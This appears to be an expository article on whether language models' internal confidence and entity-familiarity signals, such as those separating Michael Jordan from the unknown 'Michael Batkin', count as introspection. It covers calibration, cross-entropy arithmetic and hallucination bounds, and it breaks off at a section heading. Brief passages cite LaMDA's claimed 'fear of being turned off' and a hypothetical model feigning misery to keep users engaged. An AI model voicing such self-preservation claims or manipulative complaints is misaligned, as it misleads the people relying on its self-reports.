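# Internal confidence and entity-familiarity signals in language models: origin, link to self-report, and status as introspection

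## What the two signals are and why it matters where they come from

Some of the quantities a language model computes as it produces text carry information about the model itself, in particular about whether it can answer the question it was given. Researchers have closely studied two of these signals. Internal confidence is the set of probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which often match how frequently those answers are right. Entity familiarity refers to patterns of internal activity that differ between names the model can recall facts about and names it cannot.

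In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, which sport Michael Jordan plays. The model answered "Basketball". When they asked the same question about Michael Batkin, a name the model had no facts about, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. Then they removed the chat formatting and gave the model only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". The model completed the sentence with "Pickleball" and explained what pickleball is.

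A signal inside the network distinguishes Jordan from Batkin. It is much harder to say whether the apology reports that signal or is just the kind of sentence an assistant is supposed to write.

### From text to answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, over enormous amounts of text, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. "Pickleball" is a reasonable prediction for a base model, because a sentence that opens that way nearly always continues with the name of a sport.

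Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further, with example dialogues and often with rewards, to act as an assistant. At this stage models learn to decline instead of guessing. Declining for lack of knowledge is a knowledge refusal; a fluent answer that is false, or that the model has no knowledge to support, is a hallucination. (The pickleball answer came from the finished chat model running without its chat format, so it only approximates what a true base model would do.)

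A language model computes activations, which are long lists of numbers, at each layer between the input and the output. A single number in the list rarely means one thing, since most neurons serve several unrelated functions. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that respond to one recognisable property of the input, such as a mention of Texas. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations using only a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool with 30 million features.

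A probe is a simpler method, in which the researcher collects activations from examples with known labels and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from them. For example, in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked several models about their own consciousness and used probes to check the answers against the activations.

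A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means adding or suppressing a direction in the activations and checking whether the output changes. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California ones, it answered "Sacramento" instead. Similar interventions on the Jordan and Batkin questions suggest that features for familiar names suppress a default tendency to decline. The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases are the successes.

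### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. If it assigns 70% to its answer on each of ten questions, and seven of the answers are right, it is calibrated on those ten. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every value of p that the model uses. Ten questions are far too few to establish this, so researchers group many predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, which gives the expected calibration error.

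Discrimination, unlike calibration, concerns whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that AUROC does not depend on calibration. They also use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which reflects both calibration and discrimination and is better when lower.

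Three imaginary models show how far the properties can come apart. Each answers ten questions and gets six right.

| Model | Confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on every question | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B | 80% on five questions (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| C | 99% on the six right answers, 95% on the four wrong ones | 0.39 | 1 | 0.36 |

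Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which of its answers to trust, because it only needs to track its overall success rate. Model C looks very overconfident, yet anyone who learned that its 95% means "wrong" could sort its answers without a mistake. Relabelling the numbers would fix C's calibration, but it couldn't make A's confidence informative about individual questions. So a good calibration score alone is poor evidence that a model monitors its own knowledge question by question, and a bad score doesn't rule it out.

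Where the confidence number comes from also matters. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read it directly from the probabilities of the option letters. For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues defined two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without reference to any specific answer. They usually obtained P(IK) by training an extra classifier on top of the model. Both differ from verbal confidence, the figure a chat model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

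### Why a model's own testimony is weak evidence

The problem with asking a language model what goes on inside it became widely known in 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked conversations with a model called LaMDA. In them, LaMDA described "a very deep fear of being turned off". Lemoine believed that it was sentient, meaning capable of feeling. Google called his claims unfounded and fired him for breaking its data security policies.

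The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss the case in their essay *What Has Feelings?*, which YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Canada, published in full. They call the difficulty the gaming problem. A system with no feelings can draw on human-written training data to reproduce the behaviour that persuades people it has them, without any intention to deceive. The training text contains many descriptions of fear and also shows which ones people find believable. LaMDA's sentence would be real evidence of fear if it came from a person, but it is very weak evidence when it comes from a system that produces whatever a human might plausibly write next.

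Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, imagines a model that complains of being anxious and miserable when a user requests advertising copy for a soldering iron. He argues that even if the model did this whatever the prompt, a hidden instruction or a goal served by the complaints, such as keeping users engaged, would explain the behaviour better than sentience would. He concedes that the behaviour would slightly raise the probability of sentience, so the testimony is weak evidence. Training a model on text with all talk of minds and feelings removed is not a workable remedy, because language models need a corpus too large for anyone to vet.

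In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) explain why an imitated signal is poor evidence for what the original signal indicates. In their account, a mimic copies a signal from a model (here, the thing imitated) because of how a receiver responds to that signal. For example, a rattlesnake's rattle indicates a venomous bite. A gopher snake makes a similar sound by shaking its tail in dry brush, because predators treat rattling as a sign of venom. The gopher snake's own bite plays no part in explaining the sound, so the sound gives no good reason to infer that its bite is venomous.

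They argue that pretraining on human text has the same structure. It reinforces patterns solely for matching what people wrote. If people had written different things, the model's output would differ even if the world were exactly the same. Language models therefore mimic the outward signs of consciousness, so these signs don't justify the inference to consciousness that they would justify in a human.

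Schwitzgebel and Pober acknowledge limits to the argument. Later training can reward a model for correct answers or for reaching goals, so chat models are no longer pure mimics. A mimic can also have the hidden feature. For example, producing the toxin might sometimes be the easiest way for a butterfly to grow the wing pattern of a toxic species. But under the argument, S2 alone doesn't justify inferring F, so anyone who wants to show that F is present must find it directly or show that nothing could produce S2 without it.

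The same difficulty affects ordinary self-descriptions that don't involve feelings. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. They conclude that the description mimicked human self-reports and did not come from the process that generated the poem.

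### A signal with a different origin

Suppose a model has a signal that rises when the model can recall a fact and falls when it can't, and that this signal arose because it helped the model predict text about people, places and events. The gaming objection would not apply to that signal, because the model could not have copied it from human writing. Human writers have described their own uncertainty at length, but none of them has described which facts this particular network retained from its training.

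Birch applies the same reasoning to imagined simulated creatures that evolve over thousands of generations and begin to tend their wounds as insects do. He says it would be a mistake to call this mimicry, because the population has never interacted with a real insect. The mimicry objection does not apply to fish and crabs either, because they have no information about what humans find convincing.

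On this view, the wording of the Batkin answer has a different explanation from the model's choice of when to use it. The wording, including the apology and the claim to have no definitive record, comes from training on assistant dialogues and is as imitative as anything LaMDA wrote. But a stock of human phrases doesn't explain why the model uses those words for Batkin and not for Jordan, so something else must determine that.

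The mimicry argument concerns outward signs that a receiver would interpret. Predicting factual text is still predicting human text, so the training pressure behind the signal is a pressure to mimic. But an internal quantity that helps produce the outward signs is closer to the butterfly's toxin, a real feature that the mimic acquired as a means of producing them. Researchers can look for it with probes and steering, without relying on the model's self-reports.

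The other, more serious worry is that a signal might track how obscure a name looks, or how hard a question is for anyone, rather than anything about this model in particular. Kadavath and colleagues raise this worry about their own P(IK) experiments, where the model could be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer itself. Showing that a signal wasn't copied from human introspection doesn't resolve this, since a weather forecast isn't copied from human introspection either, and it is not self-knowledge.

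Escaping the gaming objection would not show that a model is conscious, either. A fuel gauge tracks the state of its car, but nobody thinks the car is conscious. Lindsey and colleagues describe primitive "metacognitive" circuits (their quotation marks), but the term commits them only to a mechanism that monitors what the model can answer. Comșa and Shanahan accept one case as minimal introspection, in which a Gemini model correctly inferred from its own output that its temperature, the setting for how random its word choices are, was low. They presume that no experience accompanied the inference.

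Some theories tie consciousness to a kind of monitoring. Birch discusses the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's proposal that consciousness requires a unit that classifies sensory representations as reliable, internally generated or noise. But that unit monitors perception, and Lau also requires that its classifications guide a rational agent's planning. It would take much more argument to show that a signal about factual recall satisfies the theory.

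### Three questions

Base models are the best place to check whether the signals arose without copying introspective talk, since nobody has yet trained them to sound like a modest assistant. But their training text contains many examples of people admitting ignorance, so showing that the signals arose independently also requires explaining why an accurate internal estimate would help a model predict text.

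A model's self-reports may not depend on these signals. Even a model with an accurate internal confidence signal could write "I'm 95% sure" because confident experts write that way. The words count as a report on the signal only if changing the signal changes the words. A correlation between them is not enough, because the difficulty of the question could affect both.

Whether these signals count as introspection depends partly on how we define the term, including whether introspection must give a model privileged access, meaning a better way of learning about its own states than an outsider with equal resources would have. It also depends on an experiment that tests whether the model predicts what it knows better than a second model trained to make the same predictions.

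## Why predicting factual text rewards a well-calibrated model

Training a base model means reducing its cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if p was 1, 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if p was 0.5, and 4.61 nats if p was 0.01. The losses over a sentence add up to −ln of the probability the model gave to the whole sentence, so training on single tokens also trains the probabilities the model gives to complete statements.

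### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose a model faces many questions with two possible answers each. It always puts 70% on its favourite answer, and the favourite is right 60% of the time. Its average loss per question is

0.6 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696 nats.

If the model lowers its confidence to 60%, the average becomes

0.6 × (−ln 0.6) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673 nats.

The model has learned nothing new about the questions and still ranks the same answers highest. The only change is that it no longer assigns them too much probability. A model that assigned 50% to every answer would have a loss of 0.693 nats, slightly lower than the overconfident model's loss.

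In general, if the favourite is right with frequency a and the model's confidence in it is q, the slope of the average loss with respect to q is (q − a) / (q(1 − q)), which is zero only when q equals a. A loss that is lowest when the stated probabilities match the true ones is called a proper loss.

The extra loss grows roughly with the square of the error in confidence, so small errors add little. Confidence of 62% where 60% would be correct adds less than 0.001 nats per question, compared with 0.023 for the ten-point error above. Training should therefore remove large overconfidence well before it removes the last percentage point or two.

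### Names the model can and cannot recall

The same arithmetic applies to "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". Suppose the sentence could name any of ten sports, and the model has no information that favours any of them. If it puts 95% on pickleball and splits the other 5% equally among the rest, its loss is 0.05 nats in the one case out of ten where pickleball is right and 5.19 nats otherwise, for an average of 4.68. If it assigns 10% to each sport instead, its loss is always ln 10, or 2.30 nats. For Michael Jordan, putting 95% on basketball is better, because the loss is 0.05 nats, compared with 2.30 for an even split.

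Now suppose a model can recall half the names in a text but not the other half. If it can distinguish the two kinds, it uses the right confidence level for each, and its average loss is about 1.18 nats per name. If it cannot, it has to use one confidence level for every name. Its top answer is right for all the recalled names and a tenth of the others, or 55% of the time overall, so its loss is lowest at 55% confidence, where it averages 1.68 nats per name. Distinguishing the two kinds therefore reduces the loss by half a nat per name, over twenty times the reduction from correcting overconfidence in the first example.

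A model that can't tell them apart is still perfectly calibrated at 55%, so the half nat is a reward for discrimination rather than calibration. Even a complete explanation of why base models are calibrated therefore wouldn't explain why they can tell Jordan from Batkin. The loss from poor predictions about unknown names better explains that ability.

### From tokens to meanings

One objection to reading any of this as self-knowledge is that the loss concerns which token comes next, and a false statement can be a very plausible continuation. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the strong claim that calibration about the next token "entails nothing" about whether an assertion is true. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give the example of trigram models, an older technology that predicts each word from the two words before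 it. These models are naturally calibrated token by token, but they mostly produce gibberish.

Part of this objection concerns the difference between tokens and meanings. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so no single token probability measures its confidence in Paris. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) address this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by defining a function B that assigns every possible answer to a class, usually of answers with the same meaning. The model's probability for a class is the sum of its probabilities for all the answers in it.

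The probability of the largest class is the model's semantic confidence. Researchers estimate it by sampling many answers to the same question (Nakkiran and colleagues took 50) and counting the share that have the most common meaning. A model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions where this share is 70%, the most common meaning is right 70% of the time. This definition covers only the most common meaning, and the theory gives no reason to expect the far stricter result that the probabilities of every class are calibrated.

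The rest of the objection is that what people write is not always true. The theory doesn't resolve this, because it counts whatever answer the text gives as the right one. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a test built from common human misconceptions. In an accurate reference work, however, the answer in the text is also the true one. The argument therefore has to be restricted to factual text, where the objection is much weaker.

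### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

A model can be well calibrated without predicting perfectly. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model only needs to be good enough that no simple adjustment to its outputs would reduce the loss by much. This condition is much easier to meet than the one in the usual explanation, which is that training pushes models towards perfect prediction and a perfect predictor would be calibrated. That argument is weak because no real model predicts perfectly.

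Nakkiran and colleagues adapt this condition to language models. For all questions on which a model's semantic confidence is, for example, 70%, their adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by the same factor, e^τ, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. A factor of about 0.64 lowers the confidence from 70% to 60%. The value of τ can differ between confidence levels but cannot depend on anything else about the question. The model is locally loss-optimal for these adjustments if no choice of τ at any level would lower the average loss.

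They prove (Theorem 7) that a model is perfectly calibrated in its top answer class if and only if it is locally loss-optimal in this sense. At τ = 0, the slope of the loss within a group of questions equals the model's confidence minus its accuracy. For the model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the slope is 0.1, so slightly reducing its confidence lowers the loss. Where confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero, and because the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of τ, no adjustment can lower it. They also prove a version for imperfect models, in which being nearly calibrated corresponds to being nearly optimal.

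The theorem doesn't establish whether real models are locally optimal. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that they are, for any adjustment a model could easily learn, because pretraining would already have found the gain. In support, they cite an earlier theorem that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from those adjustments. The conjecture is at least modest, since it doesn't require a model to be anywhere near the best possible predictor.

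This explanation also fits a difference between language models and image classifiers, some of which are badly overconfident. Developers of language models watch the loss on text held back from training and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care mainly about the number of mistakes, and often keep training while the held-out loss gets worse.

### Estimating the answer before writing it

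The remaining question is whether a language model could easily learn to shift its semantic confidence. An image classifier has an output for each class and can lower any one of them directly. A language model outputs probabilities only for the next token, so to lower its chance of eventually giving some answer, it has to start by changing the probabilities for the first word of its response.

Suppose a model is 70% confident that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but is right on 60% of the questions where it is this confident. Its answer begins with "Canberra" 35% of the time, "Sydney" 15% and "It's" 50%. After "It's", it answers Canberra 70% of the time. The formula behind Theorem 10 of Nakkiran and colleagues multiplies each first word's probability by 1 + (e^τ − 1) × g, where g is the probability that the model will answer Canberra if it starts with that word.

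| First word | Old probability | g | Multiplier | New probability, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 35% | 1 | 0.64 | 30% |
| "It's" | 50% | 0.7 | 0.75 | 50% |
| "Sydney" | 15% | 0 | 1 | 20% |

Applying the same rule again after "It's" lowers the chance of continuing with "Canberra" from 70% to 60%. The total probability of "Canberra" is then 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.60, or 60%, as intended.

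The arithmetic is simple once the model has g, but for "It's", g depends on words the model hasn't written yet. The right τ also depends on the model's overall confidence, which must be available before the first word. Theorem 10 shows that if these quantities are available at every position, a small circuit on top of the model can make the adjustment. This doesn't require the correct answer, only a prediction of the model's own answer.

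That theorem is proved, but it is too weak to complete the argument. It shows that a network could represent the adjustment, but not that training would find it. Nakkiran and colleagues write informally that a calibrated model must "know" how likely each kind of answer is before it settles on the wording, but they prove only that this knowledge would be enough for calibration. Nobody has shown that a model without it must be miscalibrated.

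They combine these steps into a claim they label heuristic. A model trained with cross-entropy will be semantically calibrated on familiar kinds of question if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed by meaning. They count this as easy if a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, can learn to do it.

The claim usefully predicts failures of calibration as well as successes. When a model works through a long maths problem step by step, it usually cannot predict its final answer from the question alone, so the mechanism should fail. Reward-based chat training doesn't minimise cross-entropy, so Theorem 7 gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues' measurements largely agree with both predictions.

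### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Base models can estimate their own accuracy well and still readily invent facts. Calibration means that a model's probabilities match how often its guesses are right, and it doesn't limit how often the model guesses. If a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates an equal probability, it is perfectly calibrated, but any date it writes down has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

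Kalai and Vempala turned this into a lower bound on how often calibrated models err. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts that no rule could predict, such as that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. It relies on Alan Turing and I. J. Good's estimate that the chance of the next observation being new is roughly the share of observations in the sample that occurred exactly once.

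Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply this to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthday facts in fresh text will be missing from the training text. A calibrated model has to assign about that much probability to birthdays it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and each person has 364 false dates and one true one, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. The model can therefore be expected to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

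Facts that appear many times have no such floor, which fits how rarely models get a country's capital wrong. References to books and articles also usually appear in several places, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. The bound doesn't explain these errors, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity could be responsible.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also derive a more general bound by using the model as a judge. They imagine an even mixture of valid statements and randomly chosen errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

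error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. When a model has no way to tell true birthdays from false ones, it gets close to half of these judgements wrong, and nearly everything it generates about those birthdays is false.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that single threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in real text. It also equals the size of the slope of the loss as all those probabilities are scaled up or down together. As in Theorem 7, if the slope weren't zero, an easy adjustment would reduce the loss. The pressure that makes base models calibrated therefore also makes them produce falsehoods.

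Filling the training text with admissions of ignorance doesn't remove the problem. In the 2025 analysis, each question has a fixed chance that the text answers it, and otherwise the text contains "I don't know". A calibrated model reproduces that rate. But the rate depends on the people who wrote the text and has nothing to do with what the model has stored. A model that learned only from human admissions of ignorance would pick up the phrase along with human timing, and would still invent birthdays wherever people tend to give one. (In real text the two are not fully independent, because people and models are both more likely to be ignorant of obscure things.)

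A language model need not hallucinate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but its outputs match real text poorly, so δ is large. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, concludes that aligned models should be poorly calibrated.

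That conclusion concerns the probabilities with which a model generates statements. A model can change those probabilities while keeping an accurate estimate of its own knowledge. A model that declines to answer whenever it is less than 50% likely to be right needs such an estimate to decline at the right times.

In the reverse case, a model shows signs of uncertainty but answers anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three samples are very few, but they suggest that the model had low semantic confidence and still answered every time. Kalai and Vempala see no conflict between their theorem and the evidence that models can detect their own hallucinations, because even an ideal predictor would make up plausible statements if prediction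 were its only goal.

### A separate signal or only well-shaped probabilities

Training on factual text rewards calibration even if the text never mentions uncertainty. Both worked examples need only factual sentences such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of basketball." If someone deleted every admission of ignorance from the training text, a model that made overconfident predictions about unfamiliar names would still have a higher loss. Human talk about uncertainty might also contribute to calibration in real models.

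The pressure toward calibration may not produce a self-monitoring signal, because the loss depends only on the output probabilities, and a very simple device can get those right. For example, a table could record how often each name appeared with each of the ten sports. It would compute the probability of a sport by adding 1 to that sport's count and dividing by the name's total count plus 10. If Jordan appeared 190 times, always with basketball, the table gives basketball 95.5%. Batkin never appeared, so each sport gets 10%. The table gives one sport a high probability for Jordan and all sports equal probabilities for Batkin, as the loss rewards, but no part of it is there to register whether a name is known. The closest is the total count, which is there to make the probabilities sum to 1.

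A neural network could work similarly. Stored associations would raise the probability of "basketball" for Jordan. With no such associations for Batkin, the network's probabilities would follow the general frequencies of sports. For one-word answers, then, the theory implies only well-calibrated output probabilities.

The case is somewhat stronger for longer answers. The value of g for "It's" depends on what the model would write next. In principle, one could compute it from the output probabilities by following every possible continuation and adding up the results, but the model cannot do this in the single step it has to choose a token. If its first-word probabilities are right across many phrasings, its internal computation probably already reflects how the answer will continue.

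Even so, this information could be spread through the computation that picks the first word, with no single direction in the activations carrying it. A model that is already calibrated has nothing to correct, so it doesn't need g for that purpose. The adapter test doesn't settle this either. If a small amount of extra training lets a model predict its own answers, the information was easy to extract, but the original model may never have used it in that form.

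A shared familiarity signal might also save computation. For an unknown name, a model should spread its probability across many possible sports, birthplaces, employers and birth years. A network could work out once whether it recalls anything about the name and reuse the result for all of these predictions. The counting table weakens this argument, because it needs no extra computation to spread its probability. But networks generalise between similar inputs, as the table does not, so an unfamiliar name that resembles a famous one might activate the famous one's associations. A shared familiarity signal would help suppress them. The features that Lindsey and colleagues found for familiar names look like such a signal. This explanation is plausible, but none of the theorems above covers it.

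The arithmetic bears on the worry that such signals only track how obscure a name is. Suppose a model recalls half of a set of equally obscure names. If it goes by obscurity alone, it has to treat them all alike, and its average loss is 1.68 nats per name, compared with 1.18 if it goes by its own memory. Cross-entropy thus rewards a model for tracking what it has itself retained, in addition to what is hard for every model. Experiments are needed to determine how much real models gain from doing this.

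This reward doesn't depend on what a model says about itself. When a factual text contains "I'm fairly sure", the phrase expresses the writer's confidence, so the model is predicting the writer and not reporting its own confidence. The model's internal confidence signal develops independently of human self-description, which protects it from the charge of mimicry. But for the same reason, this training doesn't teach the model to connect the signal to the words "I'm fairly sure". Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether some kinds of training might also produce calibrated verbal confidence, but their theory doesn't predict this.

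## Calibration measured before and after chat training

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues measured the calibration of base models in four sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, when a large model gave an option's letter a certain probability, that option was right about that often. Calibration improved with size. The largest model did well even on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, when it could see the options before choosing.

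Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was worse when a model had to write out its answer in full instead of giving a letter, and when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely. These models seem better at comparing the listed options than at judging whether any of them is right.

### Asking a model to grade its own answers

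The researchers measured P(True) by first sampling the model's answer to an open question. They then put the question and answer into a new prompt, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and read off the probability of "A". This method needs no extra training. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and the 52-billion-parameter model's answers with P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall.

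The examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. One likely reason is that they show the model how often such answers are right, which corrects its overall level of confidence but doesn't help it tell right answers from wrong ones.

P(True) is a judgement about an answer, not about the model that produced it. Models of every size separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately when a smaller model had written the answers. P(IK) is closer to self-knowledge because it is the model's prediction of its own success.

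To train the P(IK) classifier, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they put the question into the training set 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They then added a new output to the model and trained the whole network to predict the label from the question. The table gives the largest model's results after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together.

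| Task | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier | Four tasks: AUROC | Four tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

What the classifier learned from trivia carried over only partly to arithmetic questions and story passages. It ranked the arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were at the wrong level, so its Brier score was mediocre. On the story passages, its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%.

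P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%, although the classifier had been trained only on questions without added context. P(IK) therefore did not depend only on how obscure the question sounded.

Still, the training changed the whole network. The results show that a pretrained model contains information from which it can quickly learn to predict its own success, but the base model may not have been computing such a prediction already.

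### An earlier negative result

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of three language models were calibrated on question answering. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". On a set of multiple-choice tests, Google's T5 had an expected calibration error of 0.23 in its 3-billion-parameter version and 0.21 in its 11-billion-parameter version. The error for GPT-2, a conventional next-token model, was 0.24.

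Much of the conflict with the later results probably arises because Jiang and colleagues measured the probability of an answer's exact wording. In one of their examples, the correct answer "devoted" had a probability of 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94. The models also got only about 30% of the questions right, and T5 had learned to fill in gaps in text rather than to continue it.

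Wording doesn't explain all of the miscalibration. A version of T5 fine-tuned on question answering with the standard cross-entropy loss reached 77% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.095 on the same tests. On a harder set of questions, its calibration error was 0.22 because nearly all its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. Training with this loss on one kind of question did not make the model calibrated on another.

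### Calibration of meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues avoided the wording problem by measuring semantic confidence. They ran over 650 evaluations on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their four datasets contain maths problems, one at school level and one mostly at competition level. The other two are TriviaQA and SimpleQA. OpenAI researchers selected SimpleQA's factual questions to be hard for their own models.

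They used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset. For each question, they gave the model a prompt with five worked examples and sampled 50 answers. The examples led each model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or (for the maths problems) with step-by-step reasoning. For the factual questions, another language model then grouped the answers by meaning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A small model gets fewer questions right, but its samples also disagree more, so its confidence is correspondingly lower. In the multiple-choice results, by contrast, larger models were better calibrated, possibly because small models lack the skill of using lettered options.

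Models were no longer well calibrated on the maths problems when they reasoned step by step, as the theory allows. The base models became underconfident. For example, if 30 of a model's 50 worked solutions to a school problem end in the same answer and the other 20 contain various mistakes, its semantic confidence is 60%, but the most common answer to such problems is almost always right. With step-by-step reasoning, the chat models were also underconfident on school maths but overconfident on the competition problems.

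To test whether models are better calibrated when they can easily learn their own answers, the researchers trained small adapters on five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each adapter had to output final answers to a school maths problem in the same proportions as the original model, without writing anything first. For the step-by-step style, this meant skipping the reasoning. The researchers then compared each adapter's error with the original model's calibration error.

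The two errors rose together across the 15 combinations of model and answer style, which supports the theory. But the high values all came from runs with step-by-step reasoning and from the smallest model answering in sentences, so the correlation largely reflects the difference between reasoning and answering directly on a single dataset. Reasoning changes many things besides how predictable the answer is, so the correlation is weaker evidence for the mechanism than the 650 evaluations are for calibration.

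### Overconfidence after chat training

Many of the chat models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. The cleanest comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, and one that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this order because supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, while DPO does not.

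Rewards for correct answers can produce overconfidence in a simple way. Take the two-answer questions again, where the model's favourite is right 60% of the time and cross-entropy is lowest at 60% confidence. Now suppose the model instead earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives its favourite with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest when q is 1. A model that fully maximises this reward gives the same answer in all 50 samples, so its semantic confidence is 100% and its accuracy is still 60%.

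Training that went this far on every question would leave no differences in semantic confidence to measure, but the evidence suggests that it usually stops well short. Kadavath and colleagues also tested chat models they had trained with human feedback. These looked badly overconfident, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed their calibration on three tests. This setting raises every probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to sum to 1. On a question with two options, it turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. If the training had scrambled which answers got high confidence, this single adjustment could not have fixed calibration across the whole range of confidence levels.

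*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured that ranking directly in the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B, using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the model's confidence. On 5,000 TriviaQA questions, the AUROC was 0.847 for the base model and 0.833 for the chat model. Cacioli also estimated how much knowing the model's confidence reduced uncertainty about whether an answer was right. The reduction was 30% for the base model and 26% for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 14.5% and 15.7% on Natural Questions. These figures replace earlier ones from an automatic scorer that had marked many wordy but correct answers as wrong. They cover only this pair of models, in which chat training only slightly reduced how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA.

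### Which kinds of training do the damage

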